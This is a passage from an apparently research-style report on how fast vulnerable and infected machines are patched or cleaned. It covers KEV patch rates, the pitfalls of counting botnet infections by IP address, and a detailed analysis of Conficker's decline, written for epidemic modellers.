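| 7–28 | 35% | 0.22 | 5 weeks |
| 28–91 | 21% | 0.059 | 17 weeks |
| 91–182 | 13% | 0.033 | 30 weeks |
| 182–280 | 9.7% | 0.023 | 43 weeks |
| 280–364 | 9.0% | 0.006 | 3 years |

These conversions assume a constant rate within each period and count every record as a separate host, although one neglected machine can account for dozens of records.

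Companies' patching rate barely changes over the first four weeks, as would be expected with a monthly schedule. The most popular websites patched Heartbleed at more than ten times this rate in the first two days, then slowed almost at once. The later part of the company curve is less certain because Qualys' main text, written before the appendix with these figures, reports 12% of flaws still open after 90 days, while the appendix reports 21%.

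The rate also depends on when the clock starts. A week after a scan first found the flaw on a machine, 60% of the records were still open, which gives a rate of 0.51 per week. That rate measures how quickly staff respond to a scan result. A worm can infect a machine whether or not anyone has scanned it, so the other, slower rate suits an epidemic model better.

A worm with an R0 of 2 that started on the day of listing would have stopped growing after about 17 days, once half of the machines were patched. A worm with an R0 of 10 could have kept growing for about nine months.

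### Flaws that companies never finish fixing

Qualys' customers had closed 91% of their records by the end of the observation period. By contrast, the US telecoms company Verizon reports in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) that organisations fully remediated only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43.

The gap is probably due to the unit of counting. A company that patches 97 of 100 machines has closed 97% of its records but has not fully fixed the flaw. If each machine had an independent 91% chance of being patched, a company with 14 affected machines would patch them all only about 27% of the time. This is only an illustration, because unpatched machines in real companies are likely to cluster.

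If only 26% of flaws were ever fixed, the 43-day median can describe only those 26%. Half of them, or 13% of all flaws, were fixed within 43 days, which implies a rate of 0.023 per week and a mean lifetime of 44 weeks. Misreading the median as a half-life for all flaws would give 0.11 per week. The same calculation from the 13% figure's counterpart for the previous year gives 0.046 per week, so the rate at which companies fully fixed flaws roughly halved. Both of these yearly rates describe whole organisations and are too low for individual machines.

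The sample covered 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Two security companies, Qualys and Tenable (2026), supplied data. Their customers have paid to learn which flaws their systems have. Companies that don't scan for flaws probably patch more slowly, so these rates are likely too high for companies in general.

### Firewalls, VPN devices and other network equipment

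Firewalls and VPN devices sit at the edge of a company's network, where anyone on the internet can reach them. In Verizon's 2025 report, as SecurityWeek describes it, these devices made up 22% of the targets in attacks that exploited flaws, up from 3% a year earlier. Companies fully remediated about 54% of the devices' flaws during the year.

If all the flaws had been public for the whole year, the patching rate would be 0.015 per week and the mean lifetime 67 weeks. But many became public during the year. If the flaws had been public for six months on average, the rate would be 0.03 per week.

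The 54% is low for such exposed machines, but it is higher than the 38% for all KEV flaws in the same period. Companies may try harder to patch firewalls, and they have far fewer firewalls than PCs, so it is easier to patch every one. But the devices are awkward to maintain, and Tenable (2025) notes that the security software that companies use to monitor their PCs has difficulty assessing these devices.

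Qualys found an even wider range among 52 exploited flaws with detailed histories. For PCs and the programs on them, the median time to close a flaw was consistently under 14 days, or more than 0.35 per week if the median is treated as a half-life. The median was 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, the operating system of many routers and switches, and 231 days for one in F5's network equipment. On the same assumption, both correspond to 0.021 per week and a mean lifetime of 48 weeks. A single average for "the company network" would mix rates that differ at least 16-fold. Patching a router often means taking part of the network offline, so staff must wait for a maintenance window, and some devices have no patch available.

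### Exploits that arrive before the patches

For 54 of the flaws in the Symantec study, Nappa and colleagues could date the first known exploit from a public database or from Symantec's detections. At that date, a median of 86% of the computers were still vulnerable. Exploits probably appeared before they were first recorded, so the median share patched when they appeared was probably at most 14%. With 86% of computers vulnerable, a worm would have needed an R0 of only about 1.2 to grow.

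The median delay between disclosure and the first recorded exploit was 19 days. Qualys cites more recent estimates from the security company Mandiant, which put the mean time to exploit at −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025, so attackers on average began before the patch was available. The 19-day median isn't directly comparable with these means, because a few flaws exploited months before disclosure can pull a mean far below zero. In Qualys' set of 52, the earliest exploitation came 182 days before disclosure.

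Attackers were using half of those 52 flaws before disclosure, and for 88% the average organisation took longer to patch than attackers took to begin. Qualys acknowledges that the set may lean towards high-profile flaws, because it includes only those with a confirmed date of first exploitation. The comparison is also a harsh one, because first exploitation can mean one attack on one victim, and most companies may still patch before anyone attacks them. For a worm, the relevant date is the start of mass exploitation, which often comes later. For example, attackers used the Follina flaw in Microsoft's diagnostic tool against selected targets a month before disclosure, and criminal groups adopted it more widely only after disclosure.

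The 2025 KEV records also show 86% open on the day of listing, but the match is a coincidence, as the share was 92% in 2023 and 80% in 2024. In both the company data and the older home-computer data, most of the patching happened after exploitation had begun.

### AI and the patching load

AI systems that find flaws could increase the number of patches waiting to be installed or help attackers write exploits sooner. The 2026 figures do not yet show whether either is happening, because Verizon's data run from October 2024 to November 2025. According to Help Net Security, that was before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* adds that Verizon collected the data largely before the release of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that unsettled the security industry.

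Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), claims that AI is accelerating attacks "from months to hours". The DBIR's main findings on AI concern the tasks attackers used it for, not the speed of their attacks. The median attacker sought AI help with 15 known techniques, and under 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware involved rare techniques.

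The load was already growing without that surge. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 50% more KEV flaws to patch than a year earlier, and Qualys' records grew by 78%. Over the same year, the patching rate in the first four weeks after listing fell from 0.27 to 0.22 per week. Qualys attributes the fall to the volume of flaws. As a rough test, if staff could close only a fixed number of records per week, 78% more records would have cut the rate to 0.15. The rate fell much less than that, so the number of records closed per week must have risen by nearly half. Some of that increase required little extra effort from existing staff, because one update can close many records and new customers bring their own IT staff.

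The rate in 2022 was 0.13 per week, so the 2025 figure is a setback after two years of improvement. If AI-found flaws doubled the patching load and capacity did not grow, the rate would fall to 0.11 per week, and the worm with an R0 of 2 could grow for about five weeks instead of 17 days.

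## How infected machines are counted and how the counts mislead

A scan rarely reveals whether a stranger's computer is infected, so defenders usually recognise infected machines by the traffic they send, such as connections to a controller or attacks on other machines. That traffic carries an IP address, the number the internet uses to deliver replies. A botnet is a network of infected machines, or bots, that take orders from the same criminals, and Böck (2024) notes in *On IP-Based Botnet Measurements* that botnet tracking typically identifies bots by their IP addresses. But one machine can use hundreds of addresses in a week, and all the machines in an office can share one address.

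### How defenders find infected machines

A sinkhole is a server run by defenders that infected machines contact instead of their real controller. Sometimes a domain registrar redirects the controller's domain to the sinkhole. In other cases defenders register a domain before the criminals do, as Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) did in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*. They targeted Torpig, which stole bank details from Windows PCs. Torpig bots used the date to calculate which domain to contact each week, and the operators had not registered the domains for the coming weeks. The researchers reconstructed the calculation, registered the domains for three weeks from 25 January 2009 and pointed them to their own server. Each bot contacted the server about every 20 minutes, and the server logged the contact and sent back only an acknowledgement. Without a valid reply, the bots would have switched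 to a backup domain that the criminals already held.

Researchers can count machines infected with scanning malware by using a network telescope, a block of unused IP addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact these addresses, so much of the traffic they receive comes from machines looking for victims. Telescopes work well for Mirai, which infects cameras, routers and similar devices and uses them to scan the internet. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, by Böck, Levin and colleagues, uses Mirai data from a telescope of 65,000 addresses. A bot sending 25 packets per second has about a 95% chance of reaching a telescope of that size within two hours, so a short infection can go unrecorded.

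A honeypot is a decoy machine that defenders leave open to attack. It records the attackers' addresses and collects copies of their malware, which researchers run in isolation to learn how the bots communicate. Many early botnets used chat channels, where a researcher posing as a bot could read the list of members. Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues had no such list for 48% of the botnets they studied in 2007, so they checked whether domain name servers had recently looked up the controller's domain. A positive result meant that the network using that server contained at least one bot, but did not show how many.

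Peer-to-peer botnets have no central controller to replace, because the bots pass messages and files among themselves. Researchers crawl them by asking one member for the addresses of others, asking those in turn, and repeating this at regular intervals. The crawl of Hajime, a botnet of household devices described by Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, took 16 minutes per round. Hajime uses a public file-sharing network, so the crawler also had to tell bots from ordinary users by the files they offered.

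### One machine with many addresses

Internet providers often lend a customer an address for a limited time and then assign a new one. The Torpig botnet gave an unusually good measure of this IP churn because each bot sent an identifier derived from its hard disk. Stone-Gross and colleagues combined the identifier with details such as the operating system version, removed 114 machines that appeared to belong to other researchers, and counted 182,800 infected machines in ten days. In the same period, 1,247,642 addresses contacted the server, an average of 6.8 per machine, and one machine used 694.

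The number of addresses per machine depended on the provider. It was 13.4 in Germany and 2.9 in the United States, so an address count would have shown twice as many infections in Germany as in the United States, when Germany had fewer than half as many. The number was 2.4 for company networks and 13 for dial-up connections.

The gap between the number of machines and the number of addresses also depended on how long the researchers counted. In a single hour, there were 1.3% fewer machines than addresses, but over a day the two counts differed by 36.5%. More than three quarters of the machines had appeared within the first 48 hours, while new addresses kept appearing at about 4,700 per hour until the count ended.

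Böck and colleagues give a formula for this growth. If a machine keeps each address for a time d and researchers watch for a time T, they will record on average

1 + T/d

addresses for that machine: the one it has at the start, plus one for each change. With a new address every 24 hours, which is common at Deutsche Telekom, one machine appears as two in a day's count and as eight in a week's.

The researchers tested address counts on RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices that volunteers keep at home. Each device has a permanent identifier, so the true number is known. The researchers then used records of how long these devices kept each address to estimate how many machines had used the Hajime and Mirai addresses.

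| Addresses recorded per machine | One day | Seven days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPE Atlas (true number known) | 1.14 | 2.06 | 5.12 |
| Hajime (number estimated) | 1.12 | 1.90 | 4.61 |
| Mirai (number estimated) | 1.14 | 1.98 | 4.32 |

With a d of about a week, the formula gives 1.14, 2 and 5, which fits the Atlas figures well. The close agreement of the two botnets is weaker evidence than it looks, because their estimates use the Atlas durations as an input. These estimates also cover only 1.5% of the Hajime addresses and 3.9% of the Mirai addresses, mostly in Europe and North America, where Atlas had enough devices.

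Short infections also distort the estimate. If seven bots are each infected for one day of a week, on a network that changes addresses daily, the method counts their seven addresses as one bot. Most Mirai infections last only a few hours, according to earlier work that Böck and colleagues cite, so the true ratios for Mirai may be lower than those in the table.

Mirai bots can also be followed individually. In *Quantifying autonomous system ip churn using attack traffic of botnets*, Griffioen and Christian Doerr used a weakness in Mirai's random number generator to recognise the same infection after its address changed. The method needs only the traffic that the bots already send. Griffioen reports in his thesis, *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022), that it covered more than 12,000 networks over nine months. The recognisable pattern changes when a device restarts, but this matters little for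 measuring a removal rate, since a restart also clears Mirai from the device.

### Many machines behind one address

Network address translation (NAT) lets several machines share one public address. A home router does this for a household, and carrier-grade NAT does it for many customers of the same internet provider. Counting addresses therefore underestimates the number of infected machines when several of them share an address.

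In the Torpig data, 79% of the machines were behind NAT or a similar arrangement. Most of them may still have been the only infected machine at their address, but 9,336 bots shared 2,753 addresses, an average of 3.4 per address. In the Hajime data, Böck and colleagues found two or more bots active at the same time on 9.5% of the addresses, and these addresses were spread over two thirds of the networks. The bots' own identifiers revealed the sharing, and without such identifiers there is no general way to detect it.

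Published counts don't always allow for either error. DomainTools' *Conficker and a Brief Tutorial on Working With SIE Channel 80 Sinkhole* (2015) reported 700,000 addresses infected with the Conficker worm, then called them 700,000 computers. It also says that some of the addresses probably belonged to proxy servers in front of large networks with many infected machines.

### When an infected machine falls silent

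Rajab and colleagues argued that estimates of botnet size disagreed widely because nobody had defined the term properly. They distinguished a botnet's footprint, all the machines infected over a period, from its live population, the machines in contact with the controller at the same time. The Torpig botnet had a footprint of 182,800 machines but an average live population of 48,532, so roughly three quarters of the machines were out of contact in a typical hour. Some had been cleaned or were not yet infected, but many were switched off. The live population peaked when it was morning on the US west coast and evening in Europe, and was lowest twelve hours later.

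Anyone measuring removal must therefore decide how long a machine must be silent before it counts as removed. Böck and colleagues used limits of 160 minutes for Hajime and two hours for Mirai in one of their counting methods. Those limits suit a count of live bots, but a study of removal that used them would count every PC switched off overnight as cleaned up and then reinfected. A limit of several weeks avoids this, but then nobody can classify machines that fall silent in the last weeks of the study.

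A sinkhole can also lose contact with machines that are still infected, because its domain is suspended or the bots start calling other domains. The registrar suspended one of the Torpig researchers' domains on 31 January after an abuse complaint, and they kept receiving calls only because they had registered a second one. On 4 February the criminals sent their bots a new version of Torpig that called different domains. The machines were still infected, but someone who saw only the sinkhole log might have concluded that the whole botnet had been cleaned within hours.

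Observers of the same botnet can also reach opposite conclusions. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* reports that estimates of Flashback infections on Apple computers ranged from over half a million to a million for the same day. One security firm later reported a drop to tens of thousands, while another still found 700,000 bots calling in. A modeller who trusted the first firm would have concluded that owners had cleaned more than 80% of the machines within weeks.

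Whether a silent machine counts as removed also depends on the model. If a firewall blocks only the calls to the sinkhole, the machine may still infect others and should be counted as infected. If rival malware takes over a machine and stops it from spreading the original infection, a model of the original malware should count it as removed, even though nobody has cleaned it. Mirai and Hajime could well displace each other in this way, since they attack many of the same devices. Some Mirai variants also crash often, which ends the infection without anyone noticing and leaves the device vulnerable.

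### What counting errors do to the removal rate

Let N be the true number of infected machines and c the number of addresses recorded per machine, so that the count is cN. If there are no new infections, N falls at the removal rate γ. The logarithm of the count is ln c + ln N, so the count falls at

observed rate = γ − g

where g is the growth rate of c.

If c stays constant, g is zero, so a series of address counts like Torpig's, each nearly seven times too high, would still give the right removal rate. Even deliberate exaggeration would cancel out if it were consistent. eWeek's *botnet sizes exaggerated to gain more funding for defenses survey* reports a warning from the EU's network security agency that many size estimates are inaccurate because of strong incentives to exaggerate.

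A slow change in c distorts the observed removal rate most when removal is slow. Suppose the true removal rate is 0.47 per year and c grows by 10% a year. The observed rate is then 0.47 − 0.10 = 0.37 per year, or 0.0071 per week instead of 0.0090, and the mean lifetime appears to be 2.7 years instead of 2.1. After five years, the count would be 16% of its starting value, although under 10% of the infections remained. At a removal rate of 0.16 per week, the same growth in c would lower the observed rate by only about 1%.

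Carrier-grade NAT biases the estimate in the opposite direction. As providers put more customers behind each address, c falls, g becomes negative and infections seem to disappear faster than they do. If c fell by 10% a year in the same example, the observed rate would be 0.57 per year, or 0.011 per week, and the mean lifetime would appear to be 1.8 years. The real size of this effect is unknown because none of these studies measured how c changed from year to year. The direction is also less certain for counts over a day or more, because some carrier-grade systems can give a machine a different address each time it connects. Böck and colleagues removed addresses of this kind from their Mirai data.

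Ordinary NAT can bias the rate even if no provider changes anything. An address stays in the count until the last infected machine behind it is gone. With three infected machines behind one address, each removed independently at rate γ, that takes on average

1/(3γ) + 1/(2γ) + 1/γ = 1.83/γ

so the infection appears to last 83% longer than it does on a typical machine. As the outbreak shrinks, fewer addresses hide more than one infection, and c rises towards the value it would have without sharing.

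The mix of infected machines can also change c. Suppose 100 German and 100 American PCs are infected, with the address ratios found for Torpig. A ten-day count would record about 1,625 addresses. If owners cleaned all the German machines and none of the American ones, the count would fall by 82%, although only half the infections had gone. Changing the counting period has a similar effect. At the Atlas ratios, switching from weekly to daily counts would look like a 45% drop in infections.

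The points above apply to total counts. Estimates of how long infections last are worse when they come from tracking individual addresses, because an address drops out of the record when its machine is cleaned or when the provider reassigns it, and the two rates add up. With a removal rate of 0.16 per week and one address change per day, addresses would disappear at a rate of 7.16 per week. Infections that last six weeks on average would then appear to last just under a day.

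New infections also affect the totals because they offset some of the removals, but a separate count of them can help in estimating the removal rate. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that 49,294 of the Torpig machines became infected during the ten days, which leaves about 133,500 infected earlier. If the botnet's size was stable, removals must have matched the roughly 4,900 new infections per day, which implies a removal rate of 0.26 per week and a mean lifetime of 27 days. Both figures are rough, because ten days is too short to establish that the size was stable, and new infections came in bursts.

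### Infections that outlast the study

Even with perfect identifiers, a study usually ends while some machines are still infected. The lifetimes of those infections are censored, meaning that the researchers know only their minimum length.

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 new infections for ten weeks, and the true removal rate is 0.05 per week, which means an infection lasts 20 weeks on average. During the study, 393 infections end, after an average of 4.6 weeks. If the researchers average only these, they underestimate the mean lifetime by a factor of more than four. Counting the other 607 as if they had ended on the last day raises the estimate only to 7.9 weeks.

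The better method is to divide the number of removals by the total time that all machines spent infected under observation. Here that is 393 removals in 7,869 machine-weeks, or 0.05 per week, which is correct only because the example assumes a constant hazard. If removal slows after the tenth week, the true mean lifetime is longer than 20 weeks, but the data would not show it.

Infections that began before the study cause the opposite error. A long infection is more likely than a short one to be under way on any given date, so a sample taken on one day contains too many long ones. About 73% of the Torpig machines were already infected when the sinkhole began receiving their connections, and the log does not record when those infections began.

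Böck and colleagues had the same difficulty with address durations. A 28-day record can hold only one 28-day duration but more than two million one-second durations. They therefore kept only durations that began in the first 14 days and lasted at most 14 days, which gave every duration up to that limit the same chance of being included. The same rule works for infections, but it discards every infection longer than 14 days, and those may account for most of the mean lifetime.

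## How fast infected computers are cleaned: the Conficker record

Measuring infections that last for years requires long records. One of the longest for personal computers covers Conficker, a worm that began to spread among Windows machines on 21 November 2008. Four weeks earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited, but about 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history of the response commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. That is a patching rate of about 0.1 per week, close to the median for home computers in those years.

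A new version released at the end of December also spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords, so even a patched computer could catch it. The worm switched off Windows updates and common anti-virus programs and blocked the websites of security companies. This disabled the automatic tools that clean most infected PCs.

Every day, infected computers tried to contact 250 new domains for instructions. In early 2009, software companies, researchers and domain registries formed the Conficker Working Group. The group registered or blocked these domains before the worm's creators could use them, and ran sinkholes on many. The creators briefly regained control of part of the botnet that spring and used it to sell fake anti-virus software. They then abandoned it, but the worm kept copying itself.

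After early 2009, changes in the count of computers infected with Conficker depended mainly on the worm's own spread and on the people who owned or maintained the computers. The patch and the sinkholes were already in place, and the worm had no operators for most of its life. The cause of a decline is usually less certain for other botnets, because their operators may have moved the machines to another controller or stopped recruiting new ones.

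The Working Group stopped Conficker's authors from controlling the infected computers but did not get those computers cleaned. The 15 members whom the Rendon Group interviewed regarded cleanup as the Working Group's biggest failure, though some doubted that complete cleanup had ever been realistic. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's documents, cautions that the Rendon Group's conclusions are its own. But Threatpost's *Conficker Working Group* reports that Jose Nazario, who led the cleanup effort, also considered it unsuccessful. Members had discussed mailing consumers millions of CDs containing a removal program, songs and game demos.

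### From sinkhole logs to a rate of decline

In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analysed the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. Most infected computers contacted the sinkhole about once a day, so the logs covered nearly the whole botnet. The logs contained 223 million IP addresses for 2009 alone, although the botnet had only several million machines.

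To limit the effect of IP churn, the researchers counted the addresses seen in each hour and averaged the hourly counts. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off, but a constant undercount does not affect the rate of decline. The sinkholes sometimes failed, once for several weeks, and these failures looked like sudden drops in infections. The researchers therefore compared each week's count with the median for the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% of weeks that differed most.

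They then compared 62 countries, leaving out India, where internet providers put many customers behind shared addresses, and Malaysia, where the data had gaps lasting months. They divided each country's hourly counts by its number of broadband subscribers, which makes large and small countries comparable but can also affect the rate of decline. If the subscriber figure grows by 5% a year, infections per subscriber fall at a rate of about 0.001 per week even if nobody cleans a computer.

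The researchers fitted each country's data with a curve in two parts:

bots(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0))) before the peak

bots(t) = He^(−δ(t − tP)) from the peak onwards

Before the peak, infections grow at a rate r that slows as they approach a ceiling K, and t0 is the time at which they reach half of that ceiling. After the peak, at time tP, they fall from the height H by a constant percentage per week. Asghari and colleagues used the curve to compare countries on three quantities: the growth rate r, the peak height H and the decay rate δ. (They write γ for the decay rate, but here γ is the removal rate, which is not the same thing.)

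The researchers also tried the SIR model, which fitted reasonably well. But it assumes that a cleaned computer can't be infected again, which was untrue of Conficker. Also, for some countries, very different parameter values fitted equally well. The two-part curve avoids this second problem because it only describes the rise and fall of the count, without separating infection from removal.

Infections peaked around the end of 2010 in a typical country. The median decay rate after that was 0.009, which Asghari and colleagues convert to a fall of 37% per year. The rate must be weekly, because their conversion multiplies it by 52, although they describe the decline as a fixed daily percentage. A weekly rate of 0.009 gives a half-life of 77 weeks and a mean lifetime of 111 weeks, or 2.1 years. In the slowest countries the rate was about 0.005 per week, with a mean lifetime of 3.8 years. In the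 fastest, infections fell by more than half each year, so the rate was above 0.013 per week and the mean lifetime was under 1.4 years.

The number of computers still infected at the end confirms that the rate of 0.009 is per week, not per day. A year after Conficker's release, the Rendon Group put the first versions at about 6 million addresses. If the number was similar at the peak in late 2010, a weekly rate of 0.009 would leave about a million by September 2014, and a daily rate would leave fewer than 30. Asghari and colleagues report that nearly a million machines remained infected.

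The decline was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the decay rate was roughly constant for more than three years. The patching curves for web servers, by contrast, flattened within weeks. The difference is probably because the number of Conficker infections only began to fall two years after the worm's release, when the most attentive owners had already dealt with it. The remaining machines may all have belonged to people who were about equally slow to act.

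When DomainTools published its count of 700,000 addresses in October 2015, it said traffic to the sinkholes had largely levelled off. However, a slow decline would have been hard to see, because the traffic averaged about 7 megabits per second and varied by one or two megabits per second over a day. At a rate of decline of 0.009 per week, the average would take 17 weeks to fall by one megabit per second.

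### Cleanup compared with the replacement of old PCs

Conficker could infect Windows XP and Vista but not Windows 7, which came out in 2009. Replacing an old PC with a new one could therefore end an infection. To see how much of the decline in infections this could explain, Asghari and colleagues estimated how fast the market share of XP and Vista fell in each country between January 2011 and June 2013.

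In many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista. The researchers concluded that people with infected computers were less likely to upgrade than the average user. If infected machines had been retired as fast as market share fell, and there had been no new infections, the botnet would have shrunk faster than it did, even without any cleanup.

This comparison probably overstates how fast people were retiring old PCs. The market shares came from page views on about three million websites, so XP's share falls when a household buys a Windows 7 laptop, even if it keeps its XP desktop and the infection on it. New infections also offset some of the removals, so the botnet could have shrunk slowly even if infected computers were replaced at the normal pace.

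Countries that replaced their computers quickly had only a weak tendency to get rid of Conficker quickly. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.26, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

### Why some countries had more infections

Countries differed far more in how high the hourly count peaked than in how fast it then declined. The peak ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers to over 1%. Some of this difference arose because the share of people using XP or Vista varied between countries, so Asghari and colleagues divided each peak by that share.

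Two national indicators then explained 78% of the remaining variation (on a logarithmic scale). The first was the use of unlicensed software. With the other indicator held equal, countries one standard deviation above the average had peaks 5.5 times as high as those one standard deviation below it. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the copy. The second indicator was an index of how widely and skilfully people use information technology. On the same comparison, countries low on the index had peaks 2.2 times as high as those high on it.

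Asghari and colleagues conclude that these factors influenced both the spread and the cleanup of Conficker, but their regression covers only the peak. A high peak did not always mean a slow decline. Belarus had the fastest decline of all 62 countries and a peak well above the median. A modeller could use piracy rates to predict how many computers a similar worm would infect in a country, but the study gives no basis for predicting how long the infections would last from those rates.

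### National anti-botnet centres

By 2011, governments or industry associations in Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had set up national centres to speed up cleanup, and Finland had run a similar scheme since 2005. A centre typically collects addresses of infected machines from sinkholes and other sources and passes them to internet providers, which warn their customers. The customers can get help from a website or, in some countries, a call centre.

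Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect of these centres on Conficker. They compared decay rates in countries with and without a centre using a rank-sum test, which checks whether one group tends to rank above the other. The p-value was 0.54, meaning that if the centres made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

With only about seven countries in one of the groups, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the standard deviation of decay rates between countries was 0.003 per week, which is consistent with the observed range, the test would have had a good chance of detecting the centres' effect only if they raised the rate by more than 0.003, or more than a third of the median. The result therefore makes it very unlikely that the centres doubled the cleanup rate, but it is compatible with a 20% improvement.

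In 2010, most infections in every country with a centre were in the networks of consumer internet providers, not in the company or university networks that the centres did not focus on. This was still true in 2013, except in the Netherlands, where the providers' share fell from 72% to 37%. The ratio of infections at Dutch providers to infections elsewhere in the country thus fell from 2.6 to 0.6 in three years, so infections at the providers must have declined about 0.009 per week faster than the others.

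That difference is as large as the median country's entire decay rate. The two largest Dutch providers, KPN and Ziggo, had their own cleanup programmes, which may explain the difference. But the Netherlands had very few Conficker infections, so a few neglected company networks could also have produced the shift. In Ireland, Japan and South Korea, the providers' share of infections rose slightly.

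Participants in the German and Dutch schemes told the researchers that they had sent providers the addresses of computers infected with Conficker. But the providers may have put little effort into cleaning up a worm that nobody controlled any more. The German centre also opened late, in 2010, and its staff said that most of the country's response to Conficker had come earlier.

Two North American providers that warned customers on their own initiative reported that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after cleaning their machines. For licensing reasons, the providers could not hand out a removal tool and had to send people to several websites. Both had relatively few Conficker infections at the peak, which Asghari and colleagues take as a sign that the warnings helped.

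*Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016) is a later study of the Dutch centre, written for the government that had co-funded it, and covers other malware as well as Conficker. Countries with long-established centres had fewer infections per subscriber than other countries in every data source except those for GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole bank details. The rankings hardly changed over time, except that Dutch providers improved their position on spam over the period in which they launched the centre. The Netherlands had also been cleaning up slightly faster than similar countries even before its centre opened. Well-run networks may simply be more common in the countries that set up centres.

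There were probably too few warnings to affect national totals. According to van Eeten and colleagues, about 1% of Windows PCs were infected at any moment, and these PCs outnumbered the customers notified by the German and Spanish centres by roughly 100 to 1. Even if every notified customer had cleaned their machine, and all the notices had gone out within a year, the removal rate would have risen by only 0.0002 per week. Some Dutch providers also contacted customers only after two independent sources had reported the same address. An infected machine typically has less than a 1% chance of appearing in two sources, so this rule left most infections without a warning.

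### How new infections hide removals

The decay rate of 0.009 per week is a net figure. In the SIR model it equals removals minus new infections, both per infected computer:

δ = γ − βs

Because βs can't be negative, the removal rate γ is at least 0.009. It could be much higher if the worm was still infecting computers, including ones that had just been cleaned. The Honeynet Project's *KYE Conficker* mentions organisations that reported such reinfections.

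Version C of Conficker gives a rough estimate of the gross removal rate because it could not infect other computers. The worm's creators installed it on about a million computers that already had an earlier version. The Rendon Group reports that the number of addresses with C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December. That is a removal rate of 0.027 to 0.035 per week, or a mean lifetime of 28 to 37 weeks. Over the same months, the count for the earlier versions levelled off at around 6 million. If owners removed those versions just as quickly, the worm must have been infecting nearly 200,000 new addresses a week to keep the count steady.

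The estimate from version C may understate the true removal rate, because a related version, E, could infect new machines for a few weeks in April 2009 and left a copy of C on them. But removal could also have been unusually fast that year. News reports had warned of an attack on 1 April, and the publicity may have led owners to check their computers, as with the Michelangelo virus in 1992. Senki notes that public attention faded afterwards.

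Suppose the removal rate was still 0.031 per week after 2010. For a net decline of 0.009 per week, each infected computer would have had to cause 0.022 new infections per week, or about one every 45 weeks. As people replaced XP and Vista, there would have been fewer computers left to infect. If the number of vulnerable computers halved, each infected computer would cause only 0.011 new infections per week, and the net decline would speed up from 0.009 to 0.020 per week.

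The nearly straight lines that Asghari and colleagues found show no such acceleration. Either new infections were already rare by 2011, or removal slowed at about the same pace as infection. Slower removal is quite plausible, because the owners of the computers still infected were probably the least attentive. A realistic range for γ during the decline is therefore 0.009 to about 0.03 per week, or a mean lifetime of 32 to 111 weeks. A modeller who enters 0.009 as γ and then adds a transmission term counts the new infections twice, so the simulated worm will decline more slowly than the real one, or even grow.

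### Conficker and GameOver Zeus

Conficker may also have lasted longer than other infections because it did little harm. Without instructions it stole nothing, and it used few of the computer's resources, so owners had no obvious reason to look for it.

The infected machines were still at risk, because other malware could get in the same way Conficker had. Over six weeks in late 2014, Asghari and colleagues compared the addresses in the Conficker sinkhole with about 1.9 million addresses infected with GameOver Zeus. Around 284,000 addresses, or 15% of the GameOver Zeus total, appeared in both. The overlap was 6% when they compared the lists day by day, which reduces the effect of changing addresses. Two computers behind one router can also produce a match, so the overlap between machines may be lower. Even so, 6% is high for two infections that each affected only a small fraction of broadband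 customers.

GameOver Zeus also provides a comparison for the rate of decline. Researchers took control of the botnet during 2014. Van Eeten and colleagues report that the average number of infected addresses per day fell from 2,346 in October to December 2014 to 900 in January to November 2015 in the United States, and from 3,347 to 1,465 in Italy. The midpoints of the two periods are about 29 weeks apart, so the rates of decline are 0.033 and 0.028 per week, with mean lifetimes of 31 and 36 weeks, respectively.

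The same source gives average Conficker figures for both countries for 2014 and for the first 11 months of 2015. The average fell from 29,600 to 21,191 in the United States, a decline rate of 0.0067 per week, and from 32,270 to 21,740 in Italy, a decline rate of 0.0079 per week. GameOver Zeus therefore declined about four to five times as fast as Conficker in the same countries.

| Infection and period | Net decline per week | Mean lifetime at that rate |
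|---|---|---|
| Conficker after the peak, slowest countries (Asghari and colleagues) | 0.005 | 3.8 years |
| Conficker after the peak, median country (Asghari and colleagues) | 0.009 | 2.1 years |
| Conficker after the peak, fastest countries (Asghari and colleagues) | over 0.013 | under 1.4 years |
| Conficker, United States and Italy, 2014–2015 (van Eeten and colleagues) | 0.0067–0.0079 | 2.4–2.9 years |
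| Conficker C, April–December 2009 (The Rendon Group) | 0.027–0.035 | 28–37 weeks |
| GameOver Zeus, United States and Italy, 2014–2015 (van Eeten and colleagues) | 0.028–0.033 | 31–36 weeks |

Malware that empties bank accounts gives owners and banks a strong reason to act, which may explain much of the difference. But the GameOver Zeus figures cover roughly the first year after the takeover, when the quickest owners were still cleaning their machines, while the Conficker figures come from its sixth and seventh years. Some GameOver Zeus machines may also have dropped out of the counts while still infected. The counts cover only machines that were exchanging messages with other infected machines, and a machine that lost touch with all of them would start searching for a controller through generated domains instead.

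## Devices that are never patched

Microsoft had patched the vulnerability that Conficker exploited before the worm appeared, so the owner of an infected PC could at least install the patch. Many routers, cameras and television boxes have no patch, or no practical way to install one. Cleaning such a device helps only until it is infected again. It is removed for good only when its owner stops using it, so the removal rate depends on how long people keep household electronics.

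### Why the updates never arrive

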